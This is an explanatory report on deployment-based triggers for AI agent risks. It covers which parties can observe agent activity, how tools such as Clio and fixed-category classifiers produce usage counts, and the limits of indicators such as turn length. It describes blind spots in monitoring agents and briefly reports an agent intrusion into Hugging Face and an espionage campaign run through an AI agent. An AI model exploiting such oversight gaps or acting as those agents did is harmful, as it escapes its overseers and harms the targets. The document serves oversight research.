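# Using privacy-preserving usage data to trigger responses to AI agent risks

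## What a deployment trigger is and who can see agents at work

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. One way to decide what safeguards an agent needs is to test its underlying model's capabilities before release. Another is a deployment-based trigger, a rule that starts a response when a measurement of how people use released agents passes a stated threshold. The response may be a safeguard that a company switches on or a duty that a law imposes.

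A deployment trigger specifies an indicator (the thing to count), a threshold (the value that prompts a response), who does the measuring, and what the response will be. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from finance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, collects identifying information about traders who transact above a set level. It needs their identities to add up each trader's total, because one trader may use several accounts and brokers. Measuring agent use poses the same difficulty, since one business can use agents from several AI companies.

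For agents, Chan and colleagues suggest indicators such as economic transactions above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power, or a large number of sub-agents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). Some indicators appear only across a group of agents. For example, correlated price movements across many pricing agents might justify a flag for collusion, even though no single agent looks suspicious. A company could respond mildly by pausing the flagged activity until it confirms that the user approved it, much as a bank freezes a card after an odd purchase.

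Under a hypothetical rule, once agents issue more than 100,000 refunds a month without human approval, the company running the model must make sure that a person confirms each large refund. This rule has an indicator, a threshold, a measurer and a response, but whether it would work depends on who can see a refund happen and how much of it they can see.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do under set conditions, usually before release. A trigger based on one has the same four parts with different contents: the indicator is a test score, the developer or an outside tester measures it, and the response can come before any customer uses the model. This is a great advantage over a usage trigger, which cannot fire until the use has happened. But a test score describes only the model, and much of an agent's risk comes from what people attach to it. Chan and colleagues list fine-tuning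 (extra training for a narrower purpose), connections to outside tools, and software that chains calls to a model so that it can pursue a goal. Testing before deployment does not account for these. The model behind a shop's customer-service agent gets the same score whether the shop lets the agent only read orders or also issue unlimited refunds.

Tests and usage records can also give very different pictures of the same systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, with records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of the stretches of work between stops lasted less than about 42 minutes. The numbers are not directly comparable, because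 METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need, while Anthropic measures the agent's elapsed time. Anthropic thinks neither kind of measurement gives a complete picture of how independently agents act.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service agent on a model that it rents from an AI company. The AI company runs the model and answers requests to it, which makes it the provider. The shop builds the product on top and is the deployer. The customer who writes in is the user. (Chan and colleagues call both companies deployers, since both serve an AI system to someone else. The two need separate names here because they see different things.)

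The customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software sends this message to the provider, along with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use. The model replies with a request to look up the order. This is a tool call, a single request by a model to use a tool, and it is the smallest unit for counting agent activity. The shop's software, not the model, runs the search and sends the result to the provider in a second request. The model then replies with a tool call for a £40 refund, which the shop's software passes to a payment company that moves the money. The shop's software sends the confirmation in a third request, and the model drafts a message to the customer.

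That makes three requests and two tool calls. Together they form one session, the linked sequence of steps that an agent takes on one piece of work. Each company's computers record times, account numbers, amounts and perhaps the text itself. Records that a system collects automatically while it runs are called usage telemetry, and they are the only information a deployment trigger can use.

Whether the shop's refund software counts as an agent depends on the definition, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed one. Anthropic counts a system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, which the refund software clearly does. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts directly in the world, towards distant goals, with little human direction. By that standard, software that refunds broken kettles under fixed instructions is a marginal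 case. The tool-based definition is cruder, but it gives a trigger something to measure, because a computer can count tool calls.

### Six vantage points on the same refund

| Who | What they see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| User (the shop's customer) | Their own messages, the replies, the money arriving | The agent's instructions and tools; every other customer's session; often, whether a person stepped in |
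| Deployer (the shop) | Whole sessions of its own agent, the results of each tool call, any approval by staff | Every other company's agents |
| Cloud reseller (if the shop rents the model through one) | Requests and replies that pass through its service, and the customer's account | What the shop's software does with a reply; use of the same model through other channels |
| Model provider | Calls to the model and the accounts behind them; whole sessions where it runs the agent product itself | Whether an action really took place; later human review; traffic through some resellers; copies of models on other people's machines |
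| Owner of the tool (the payment company) | Each refund request that reaches it, and whether the money moved | The conversation, the reason for the refund, the agent's other tools; often, whether software or a person made the request |
| Regulator | What the others report, and what it can demand by law | Any direct view of agents at work |

The invented rule counted refunds that agents issue without human approval, which requires knowing that an agent asked for the refund, that no person approved it, and that the money moved. The payment company is sure only that the money moved. The provider can see that the model asked for the refund, but has to guess whether a person approved it and whether the money moved. The shop knows all three facts, but only about its own refunds, and it may not want to share them. It may also not have kept the records, since a deployer can respect its users' privacy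 by choosing not to store inputs, as Chan and colleagues point out.

Many businesses rent models through a cloud company that they already use, which can prevent the model's maker from seeing the traffic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to several companies' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each model's software into accounts that the model's maker cannot enter, so the maker has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that for certain models AWS keeps some or all traffic for up to 30 days to look for misuse, with exceptions for some customers, and does not share this material with the maker. So a rule that requires "the provider" to count refunds has to specify which company that is. If the model's maker does the counting, the total will omit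 every shop that buys through Bedrock, even if none of them is trying to hide.

The owner of a tool has the firmest evidence that something happened but knows the least about why. This is partly by design. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, a tool's server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other tools' servers. The full history stays with the application that calls them. This is good for privacy, but it means the payment company cannot tell a refund for a broken kettle from one that a fraudster talked the agent into. The company also cannot easily count agents. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would mark a request as coming from an agent, but warn that agents could skip the official interface and operate a website as a person would. Any count from the tool's side is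 therefore likely to be too low.

Regulators have the least direct view of agents at work because all their information is second-hand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, finds that providers can generally meet the Act's duties to update risk assessments and documentation with periodic reports, which may not let a regulator monitor agents effectively. It recommends ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice, and adds that better-drafted rules alone will not provide this because regulators also need staff, money and technical infrastructure.

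*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an observability gap. A party that an agent harms sees the agent's behaviour but not the model calls or the account behind it, while the provider sees the calls and the account but not their effects outside. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an automated attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. The attacking agents were part of an internal test and served no customer, so a trigger that counted customer traffic would have missed them. The case supports the 2024 call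 by Chan and colleagues for visibility to cover agents that an organisation deploys only for itself.

### Why a provider sees whole sessions in one place and single calls in another

Of the six parties, the provider seems best placed to do the measuring, because one provider serves thousands of businesses. But how much it sees depends on which of its products each business uses.

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic can link related requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. It can measure how long the agent runs, and record when a person interrupts and when the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic has since used such records to study about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. The records cover a narrow range of work because people use Claude Code overwhelmingly to write software, so they would never include an agent handling a refund, for example.

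The shop's agent reaches the model through the public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. Anthropic reports that it has "no reliable way" to link independent API requests into sessions. It therefore studies individual tool calls, along with the instructions and conversation sent with each, and cannot reconstruct how separate actions add up over time.

The design of the interface explains much of this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes it as stateless, meaning that the provider's side does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the customer's software sends the full history every time. In the kettle case, the third request contains everything from the first two. The provider could perhaps rebuild a short, simple session by matching histories, but this is less reliable in other cases because the customer's software chooses what history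 to send. Anthropic's documentation allows developers to insert replies that the model never gave. An agent may also split its work among sub-agents, each with its own history, or start a new history for each item. Suppose the shop's agent works through a backlog of complaints overnight and opens a new conversation for every refund. To the provider, one agent running for hours with nobody watching could look much like several hundred customers writing in.

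Two newer products leave more of an agent's work with the provider when a business adopts them. An optional API feature, still in beta, keeps the conversation on the provider's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. The provider keeps much more when it hosts the agent itself. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which Anthropic supplies the loop that runs the agent and stores each session's history and outputs on its servers until the customer deletes them. This is true even when the agent acts on the customer's own machines. If the shop moved its refund agent there, the provider would hold whole sessions instead of separate requests, though the agent would be no more or less dangerous. So how much a provider can measure depends on how the customer chose to build the agent, which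 has little to do with risk.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a harmful agent through the provider's logs, and they assume the logs include a session identifier for each call. Based on Anthropic's description, that assumption seems optimistic for ordinary API traffic.

Without sessions, a rule has fewer indicators to use. It can use total tool calls, but that count gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps. Anthropic warns that its sample of API calls over-represents such work, for example software projects with repeated file edits. Tool calls might cross a threshold because one kind of agent began taking more steps, with no increase in the number of agents or in the harm they could do. On the API, a rule cannot use anything that depends on order or duration, such as how long an agent runs before a person checks it, unless the customer supplies the links between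 calls.

Even a perfectly linked session would not show whether the refund took place. The provider receives only what the shop's software sends, and that software may have altered or filtered the outside content first. Anthropic says it cannot determine whether the financial trades its model orders are executed. It believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. An agent that seems to act alone may also have a person reviewing its work later. Under the invented rule, the provider would count refunds that models requested with no approval visible to the provider. That count is usable as long as nobody mistakes it for refunds paid without approval.

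### Agents with no outside provider

Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, known as weights, for anyone to download. If the shop runs such an open-weight model on its own machines, it is its own provider, and the company that trained the model sees none of the requests. Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from the scope of their tracing method because there is no outside log to search.

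Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host open-weight models for customers. Calls to these models pass through the host's systems and are tied to an account, just as calls to a closed model are. Companies can't see how people use models they run themselves. They may also see only part of what an agent does when a user assembles it from several companies' systems, and Chan and colleagues note that each company may then see too little to think its part in the activity significant.

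It is uncertain how much agent activity falls into the blind spot. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that hosted models probably account for a substantial fraction of activity, because the most capable models were available only that way and hosting is convenient. Chocron and colleagues made the same argument in 2026 and extended it to criminals, citing an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets that ran on Claude Code. Neither group offers a measured share. Convenience is a persuasive reason to expect ordinary businesses to use hosted models. The criminal cases are weaker evidence, because such cases come to light partly through a provider's logs, and agents that leave no such logs are the least likely to be discovered.

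Two other parties could restore some visibility. A company that rents out computing power might notice a very large deployment from the resources it uses, and ask the customer to show that it keeps proper records. Tool owners could refuse agents that carry no identifier. Chan and colleagues describe both options but are wary of them. A few companies dominate the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Shutting out unidentified agents would push people towards the few companies able to certify them. Neither measure would detect a small agent running on an office computer. This may be tolerable for the refund rule, since a payment company still sees the money move. But if an agent only writes and runs code on its owner's computer, there may be nobody else who can see what it does.

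### Why providers have published so little

Providers still hold more information about agents than anyone else, and until recently they released almost none of it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), Anthropic's paper on its tool for analysing usage in aggregate, gives four reasons. Users put sensitive personal and business information into these systems, so studying the records conflicts with protecting the people in them. Having employees read conversations raises ethical problems, because the work is repetitive and some of the content is distressing. Usage figures could reveal information about a company's customers to competitors, which discourages release even where it would serve the public. People also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

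Clio addresses the burden on reviewers and the scale of usage by having a model read the conversations and report only groups of similar ones. This also helps with privacy, though how much is a separate question. No analytical tool removes a company's competitive reason to keep quiet about its customers. That reason might be weaker if every provider had the same duty to report, or if reports went to a regulator in confidence.

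The Clio paper's results also excluded business customers, including everyone who used the model through the API, so a shop's refund agent could not have appeared in them. Anthropic's 2026 study of agents did include API traffic. According to the study, its data exist because the company chose to build a way to collect them, and another provider could choose not to.

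## Turning private conversations into usage counts

Clio gives each group of similar conversations it reports a name, a short description and a size. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in 2026, but the basic method is the same. Following one conversation through the tool shows how it produces a count and what it leaves out.

Suppose the owner of the online shop also has a personal account on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. She pastes in a message from a customer, Daniel Holt of Leeds, whose £40 kettle arrived cracked, and asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft a polite reply. She then asks for a script that reads each day's complaints and refunds anything under £50 without checking with her. A regulator worried about unattended refunds would want to count this conversation because of the second request.

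### One conversation, step by step

An analyst first chooses a pool of stored conversations, which may be all the traffic from one week or a subset found with a text search or a yes/no question that a small model answers about each conversation. Before the 2024 US election, Tamkin and colleagues used such a question to pick out conversations about American politics. Clio then works on a random sample. If analysts draw whole conversations, each one has an equal chance of selection. If they draw individual replies and then keep one per conversation, long conversations are more likely to be selected, and the shop owner's short exchange is less likely to appear. The two methods can therefore give different percentages for the same activity in the same week of traffic. Sampling reduces the number of transcripts but leaves their text unchanged, so Mr Holt's name is still in them.

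The next step is facet extraction. A facet is a question that Clio applies to every conversation in the sample. A simple program can answer some facets, such as how many messages the user sent. For others, a model reads the whole transcript (in 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model). One of the main facets is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model is instructed to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. For the kettle conversation, the answer might be that the user wanted a reply to a customer whose goods arrived damaged, and a script to issue refunds. The output for each transcript is this summary, the language and the number of messages. The grouping that follows uses only the summary, so if the summary omits the script, the script won't be counted.

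Clio then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The 2024 version used a publicly available model that produces 768 numbers for each text and gives similar texts similar numbers. A summary about a cracked kettle should be close to one about a torn jacket, even if they share few words. The facet determines which conversations end up close together. If the facet had been the user's prompting style, the shop owner's conversation might have been close to that of a student who writes in the same clipped way.

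Clio groups conversations using k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a number of clusters, *k*, that the analyst chooses. Each point is the list of numbers for one conversation. The algorithm places *k* centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

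The number of clusters, *k*, has a large effect on any count. The average cluster size is the number of conversations divided by *k*, so doubling *k* halves it even if usage hasn't changed. Tamkin and colleagues say that *k* can run to many thousands, but they withhold the exact values, which would help people estimate how much coordinated activity could escape notice. They also describe the conversations as spread along a continuum with few natural gaps, so the boundary between "replies to unhappy customers" and "business emails" depends partly on where the cluster centres happened to settle.

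A more capable model then labels each cluster. It compares 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster with the 50 nearest summaries from outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. The label consists of a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description. The shop owner's cluster might be named "Draft replies to customers about damaged or missing goods". If only three of the 50 summaries mention scripts, the name probably won't mention them. As one of several privacy protections, Clio removes clusters that have fewer than a minimum number of users or conversations (the aggregation minimum).

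Thousands of clusters are too many to read, so the last step arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio embeds the cluster names and descriptions and gathers them into neighbourhoods of about 40. A model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to one parent, and renames the parents to fit what they received. The number of categories shrinks by a constant ratio from one level to the next:

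n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here *n_l* is the number of clusters at level *l*, and *L* is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. The model can deviate from these targets.

An analyst sees each cluster's name, description and size, and can break it down by other facets such as language. Our example conversation is now counted once in a category that might be called "Assist with business communication". If the summary had emphasised the script, the conversation might have been counted under "Web and mobile application development", the largest category in a million Claude.ai conversations from October 2024, with over 10% of them.

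### How well the pipeline recovers topics

Anthropic's staff checked individual steps by hand. The flagged conversations in the table are ones that its safety systems had marked as potentially harmful.

| What reviewers checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the summary matched the conversation | 200 conversations, half random and half flagged | 96% accurate overall; 93% for random and 98% for flagged |
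| Whether a cluster's title fitted its contents | 183 clusters, with 5,904 assignments | 99% of titles accurate for random conversations, 96% for flagged |
| Whether conversations belonged in their cluster | The same clusters | About 3% of each cluster, on average, did not clearly belong |
| Whether a higher-level title fitted its contents | 183 higher-level clusters, with 1,094 assignments | 97% accurate |

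The summaries failed mainly on long conversations with several topics, where the model sometimes left out part of what the user wanted. It tended to keep the more harmful request if there was one. That helps a safety team, but a request involving a script that refunds kettles does not look harmful, so the model might well leave it out.

Because mistakes in one step can feed into the next, Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole chain. They wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics under each, then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the original topics. Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. Clio reconstructed the known distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

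This is good evidence that summarising and clustering preserve broad topics, but the test was easier than using the tool for a trigger would be. Claude had the correct list of topics for the final step, which nobody has for real traffic. The topics had nearly a thousand conversations each on average, so the result doesn't show how the tool handles an activity that makes up one conversation in ten thousand. Claude also wrote the conversations it sorted, and these may be tidier than what people really type.

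Accuracy fell to 84% on a parallel set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's evasiveness on these topics made both the test conversations and the sorting worse. Some of the topics also overlapped. When Clio had to create its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", an accurate label that an analyst could not use to count them.

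Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for ordinary chats. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the small model to read the transcripts. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes an average length of 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Agent sessions can be far longer. Reading 100,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500 at the same prices, which is still small for a large provider.

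All these accuracy figures come from facets about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions against citing them for facets that judge how the model behaved or how the user felt, because the 2024 paper did not validate those. Many of the facets that a trigger for agent risks might use are of this kind, such as whether an agent went beyond its instructions.

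The paper did test one judgment, a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning a conversation was. On the same 200 conversations, Claude's scores and the human reviewers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.84, which means they put the conversations in a similar order. If Claude had scored every conversation one point too high, the correlation would barely have changed, but the number scoring 4 or more could have risen sharply. The score is therefore better for deciding which conversations to review first than for counting how many are dangerous.

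### Why a cluster's size is not a measure of prevalence

The 2026 appendix gives guidance to outside researchers who had received results from Anthropic. It describes several errors, most of which come from how the tool asks the model questions.

The model answers a facet even when the conversation contains no relevant information. In Anthropic's example, the facet is users' attitudes to running, and someone who asks for book recommendations might be grouped with people who dislike running, on the theory that readers prefer to sit down. Similarly, if the model must identify what went wrong in each conversation and cannot answer "nothing", it will report a problem anyway, and the resulting clusters will exaggerate how often and how seriously things go wrong. If an analyst asked how the refund agent had exceeded its authority in each session, every session would be counted as overreach.

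Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such facets. Its remedy is to add an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to select suspicious conversations before clustering. Facet questions also need careful wording. In one set of results for the outside researchers, staff removed a facet because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

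Category descriptions also tend to overstate harm. The prompts that generate category names slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which suits a safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem. Claude also tends to name issues, even minor ones. Legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedges can become "overconfidence". The label then covers every conversation in the group, including those milder than the ones that inspired it.

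In the 2024 review, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. Labels tend to reflect a cluster's most worrying conversations, so the errors don't cancel out. A conversation that fits its label can still be counted incompletely, because Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. The shop owner's conversation is one of these, so it is counted under either customer emails or refund scripts, but not both.

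The clusters also change from run to run. The model words its summaries slightly differently each time, and these small differences can split one topic across several clusters or merge two topics into one. For example, a first run might produce a cluster of 1,200 conversations about automating refunds, while a second run on the same conversations produces one cluster of 700 about refund scripts and another of 500 about customer-service automation. Someone comparing the two runs could wrongly conclude that refund automation had fallen by about 40%. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to report, so one published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

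For these reasons, Anthropic advises against treating clusters as precise measurements of how often something happens. A cluster can show that a kind of conversation exists and roughly what it looks like, but its size depends on what people did and also on the question, the wording of thousands of summaries, the value of *k* and chance. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends classifiers with a fixed set of categories.

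### Sorting conversations into fixed categories

With fixed categories, an analyst lists the possible answers before looking at the data. A model assigns each conversation to an answer, and a program adds up the totals. This uses the first part of the Clio pipeline but skips embedding and clustering. The aggregation minimum can apply to the totals in the same way.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a project that tracks how people use Claude for work, is built on this method. Its first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), takes its categories from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks that make up each occupation. O\*NET lists too many tasks to show a model at once, so the researchers used Clio's hierarchy method to arrange them into a tree with 12 categories at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom.

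A screening question first checks whether each conversation might involve an occupational task. The model then chooses one of the 12 top categories, then one of the categories beneath it, and so on down to a single task. In the kettle conversation, the top-level choice would probably decide the result, because a model that picks customer service can't reach the software tasks in another branch. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and found similar overall results. That is reassuring for a survey of the whole economy, but a trigger may depend on the second task in a small share of conversations.

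From a million conversations in December 2024, they concluded that 37.2% involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. They checked the sorting of 150 conversations by hand and judged the chosen category acceptable for 95.3% at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of single tasks. The 150 were conversations on which users had submitted feedback, so they may differ from ordinary ones.

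Handa and colleagues also had the model classify how each person worked with Claude. The five options included "directive", for handing over a whole task with little interaction, and the prompt encouraged the model to answer "None" when it was unsure. Reviewers agreed with the label in 90.7% of 150 conversations. A label for conduct is closer than a topic label to what an agent trigger needs, and this result shows that a carefully defined question about conduct can work. The label still covers only the conversation, and the researchers point out that a user who appears to hand over a whole task may rewrite the result afterwards.

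They then compared the two methods by matching Clio's clusters, from a separate sample of about 2.8 million conversations, to the same O\*NET tasks. The correlation between the two methods was at least 0.95 for broad groups of occupations, but fell as low as 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. The samples covered different weeks and used different exclusions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Handa and colleagues attribute the weak result for tasks to overlapping entries in O\*NET and to conversations that involve several tasks. Clusters look reliable enough to show that many people use Claude to write software, but not to count how many use it for a particular task.

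*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's researchers, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. An internal tool removed personal information, and a model then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages for context because a message like "10 more" means nothing by itself. The labels came from five fixed lists, ranging from a yes/no question about paid work to a set of more than 300 work activities.

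The study shows how a sample can produce a count for a whole service. OpenAI knows the exact number of messages sent on its consumer plans each day, and the sample supplies the share of each kind. In June 2025 there were about 2.6 billion messages a day, and the classifier labeled 27% of the sample as likely to be work. That gives about 716 million work messages a day, although the model classified only a tiny fraction of them. A refund trigger could similarly multiply the exact total of tool calls by the sampled share that involve refunds.

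To check the labels, Chatterji and colleagues compared them with people's labels for 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If there are two equally common labels, the raters would agree by chance 50% of the time, so 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.8.

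| Question | Model against most common human label | People against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message work-related? | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Is the user asking, doing or expressing? | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| What is the topic? (seven groups) | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Was the user satisfied with the exchange? | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The question in the bottom row had a fixed set of answers, including "unknown", but the model still did little better than chance, and people did little better. A trigger about behaviour can face the same problem. A closed list removes the instability of clusters, but it doesn't help when the text doesn't answer the question. Handa and colleagues got high agreement on a question about conduct partly because their reviewers judged whether the model's label was the best one. In OpenAI's test, people chose labels independently, which is a harder standard, so the 90.7% and the kappas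 are not directly comparable.

The mistakes were also uneven. OpenAI's model chose "practical guidance" more often than people did, and "seeking information" and "technical help" less often. A larger sample would not correct this, because the model would keep making the same mistakes. The error might do little harm if it stayed constant and the rule depended only on growth, but a new version of the classifier could change it. The design of the threshold has to address how much such errors undermine a numerical limit.

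### Which method suits a trigger

A trigger needs a number that means the same thing each time somebody calculates it, and fixed categories come much closer to providing one than clusters do. The trigger rule can state the question, the list of answers and the sampling method. If the provider replaces the model that sorts conversations, it can run the old and new models on the same conversations and report the difference.

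A fixed list can identify only the uses its writer thought of. O\*NET describes past jobs, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture tasks that AI creates. OpenAI's topic list includes "other" and "unclear", so the model doesn't have to force an unusual request into a familiar category. A sudden increase in "other" would suggest that the list was out of date, but it wouldn't show what people were now doing.

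Clusters are good at revealing uses that analysts didn't know to look for. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and a list of prohibited content would have missed them all. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. For this work, Clio ran without the aggregation minimum, and a small group of staff could link results to accounts. Similarly, an analyst who didn't know that shop owners had begun to ask for refund scripts could learn it from a cluster, then write a category for those requests and count them properly from then on.

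Clusters can also reveal mistakes in a fixed classifier. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's concern scores with the share of conversations in each cluster that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two had a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers flagged harmless conversations about Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics and CVs. They also flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. A provider that relied on those classifiers for a trigger would have counted some harmless conversations as threats and missed some real violations.

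It makes sense, then, to use clusters to decide what to count and fixed categories to count it. Anthropic also recommends then clustering inside a category to see what it contains. If refund requests doubled, the clusters could show whether fraudsters or a big new retailer caused the increase. Clusters alone should not trigger a response. Tamkin and colleagues regard the clustering output as preliminary and say it needs further validation before anyone bases a decision on it. They did not take automated enforcement action based on clusters alone.

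Neither method is good at finding rare events. Clio only identifies patterns across many conversations, so a single case of extreme misuse would not form a cluster. A fixed category could catch it, but only if the conversation was sampled, and a sample of one conversation in a thousand would miss it 99.9% of the time. A trigger for rare and severe events therefore has to examine all traffic, as safety classifiers do.

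### Comparing providers' figures

Other analyses follow a similar pattern. Tamkin and colleagues mention a 2024 study that sorted 80,000 conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 broad categories, and an earlier OpenAI study that identified 66 common uses from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. The Anthropic and OpenAI papers described here give far more detail, and both companies published most of their prompts. OpenAI also released its classifier's labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages, so outsiders can label the same messages and see where they disagree with the classifier, which they cannot do with private traffic.

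The published results differ, however. Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in Anthropic's Economic Index. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Index's screening question, which removes conversations with no possible link to an occupation. Another difference is that OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations, so a long debugging session weighs more heavily in OpenAI's figures.

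The studies also differ in what they exclude. The ChatGPT sample left out users who had opted out of model training, conversations that users had deleted, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a count of misuse that left out banned accounts would miss many of the people it was meant to find, and a provider that banned more of them would appear to have less misuse. Both studies, like the Clio paper, also left out business customers. A law that applied one threshold to both companies would have to specify the unit, the exclusions and the list of categories to make their numbers comparable.

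## Counting what agents do

An agent can take a hundred actions after a single message, so a count of messages or conversations gives little idea of how much agents do. Researchers who study agents have instead counted tool calls, stretches of uninterrupted work, approvals by a person, and tools that developers can install. Any of these could serve as the indicator in a deployment trigger, but all can change when the risk has not.

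Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the comparison with METR's estimate, combines complete Claude Code sessions with a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by thousands of customers' agents on the public API.

Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each sampled API call, with options such as "not inferable" for unclear cases. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 on risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one means it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged each cluster's scores.

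| Measure | Finding | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat | Claude Code |
| Use of full automatic approval | About 20% of sessions for newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions | Claude Code |
| Calls from agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% | API |
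| Calls with a person apparently involved | 73% | API |
| Calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% | API |
| Calls for software engineering | Nearly 50% | API |

### How long agents run

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds and barely changed during the study. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled in about three months, rising smoothly even as Anthropic released new models. Better models alone would probably have caused sudden jumps, so Anthropic suggests users were also trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious work. The newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound after the January dip when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which may mean new models matter more than the earlier smooth rise suggests.

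Mistakes in a long turn can build up before anybody looks, which is a reason to track turn length. But turn length measures elapsed time, which depends on how fast the model runs. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes, with the same work and the same opportunities for error. Sub-agents working in parallel also shorten turns. Either change could bring turn length below the indicator's threshold while agents were doing more.

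New users can have a similar effect. Suppose people run a million turns a week and 1,000 last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers add another million turns, all short, only one turn in 2,000 is that long and the percentile falls, even though people leave agents alone for long periods as often as before. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects this contributed to the decline, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Extra short turns wouldn't affect a rule that counted turns over 45 minutes.

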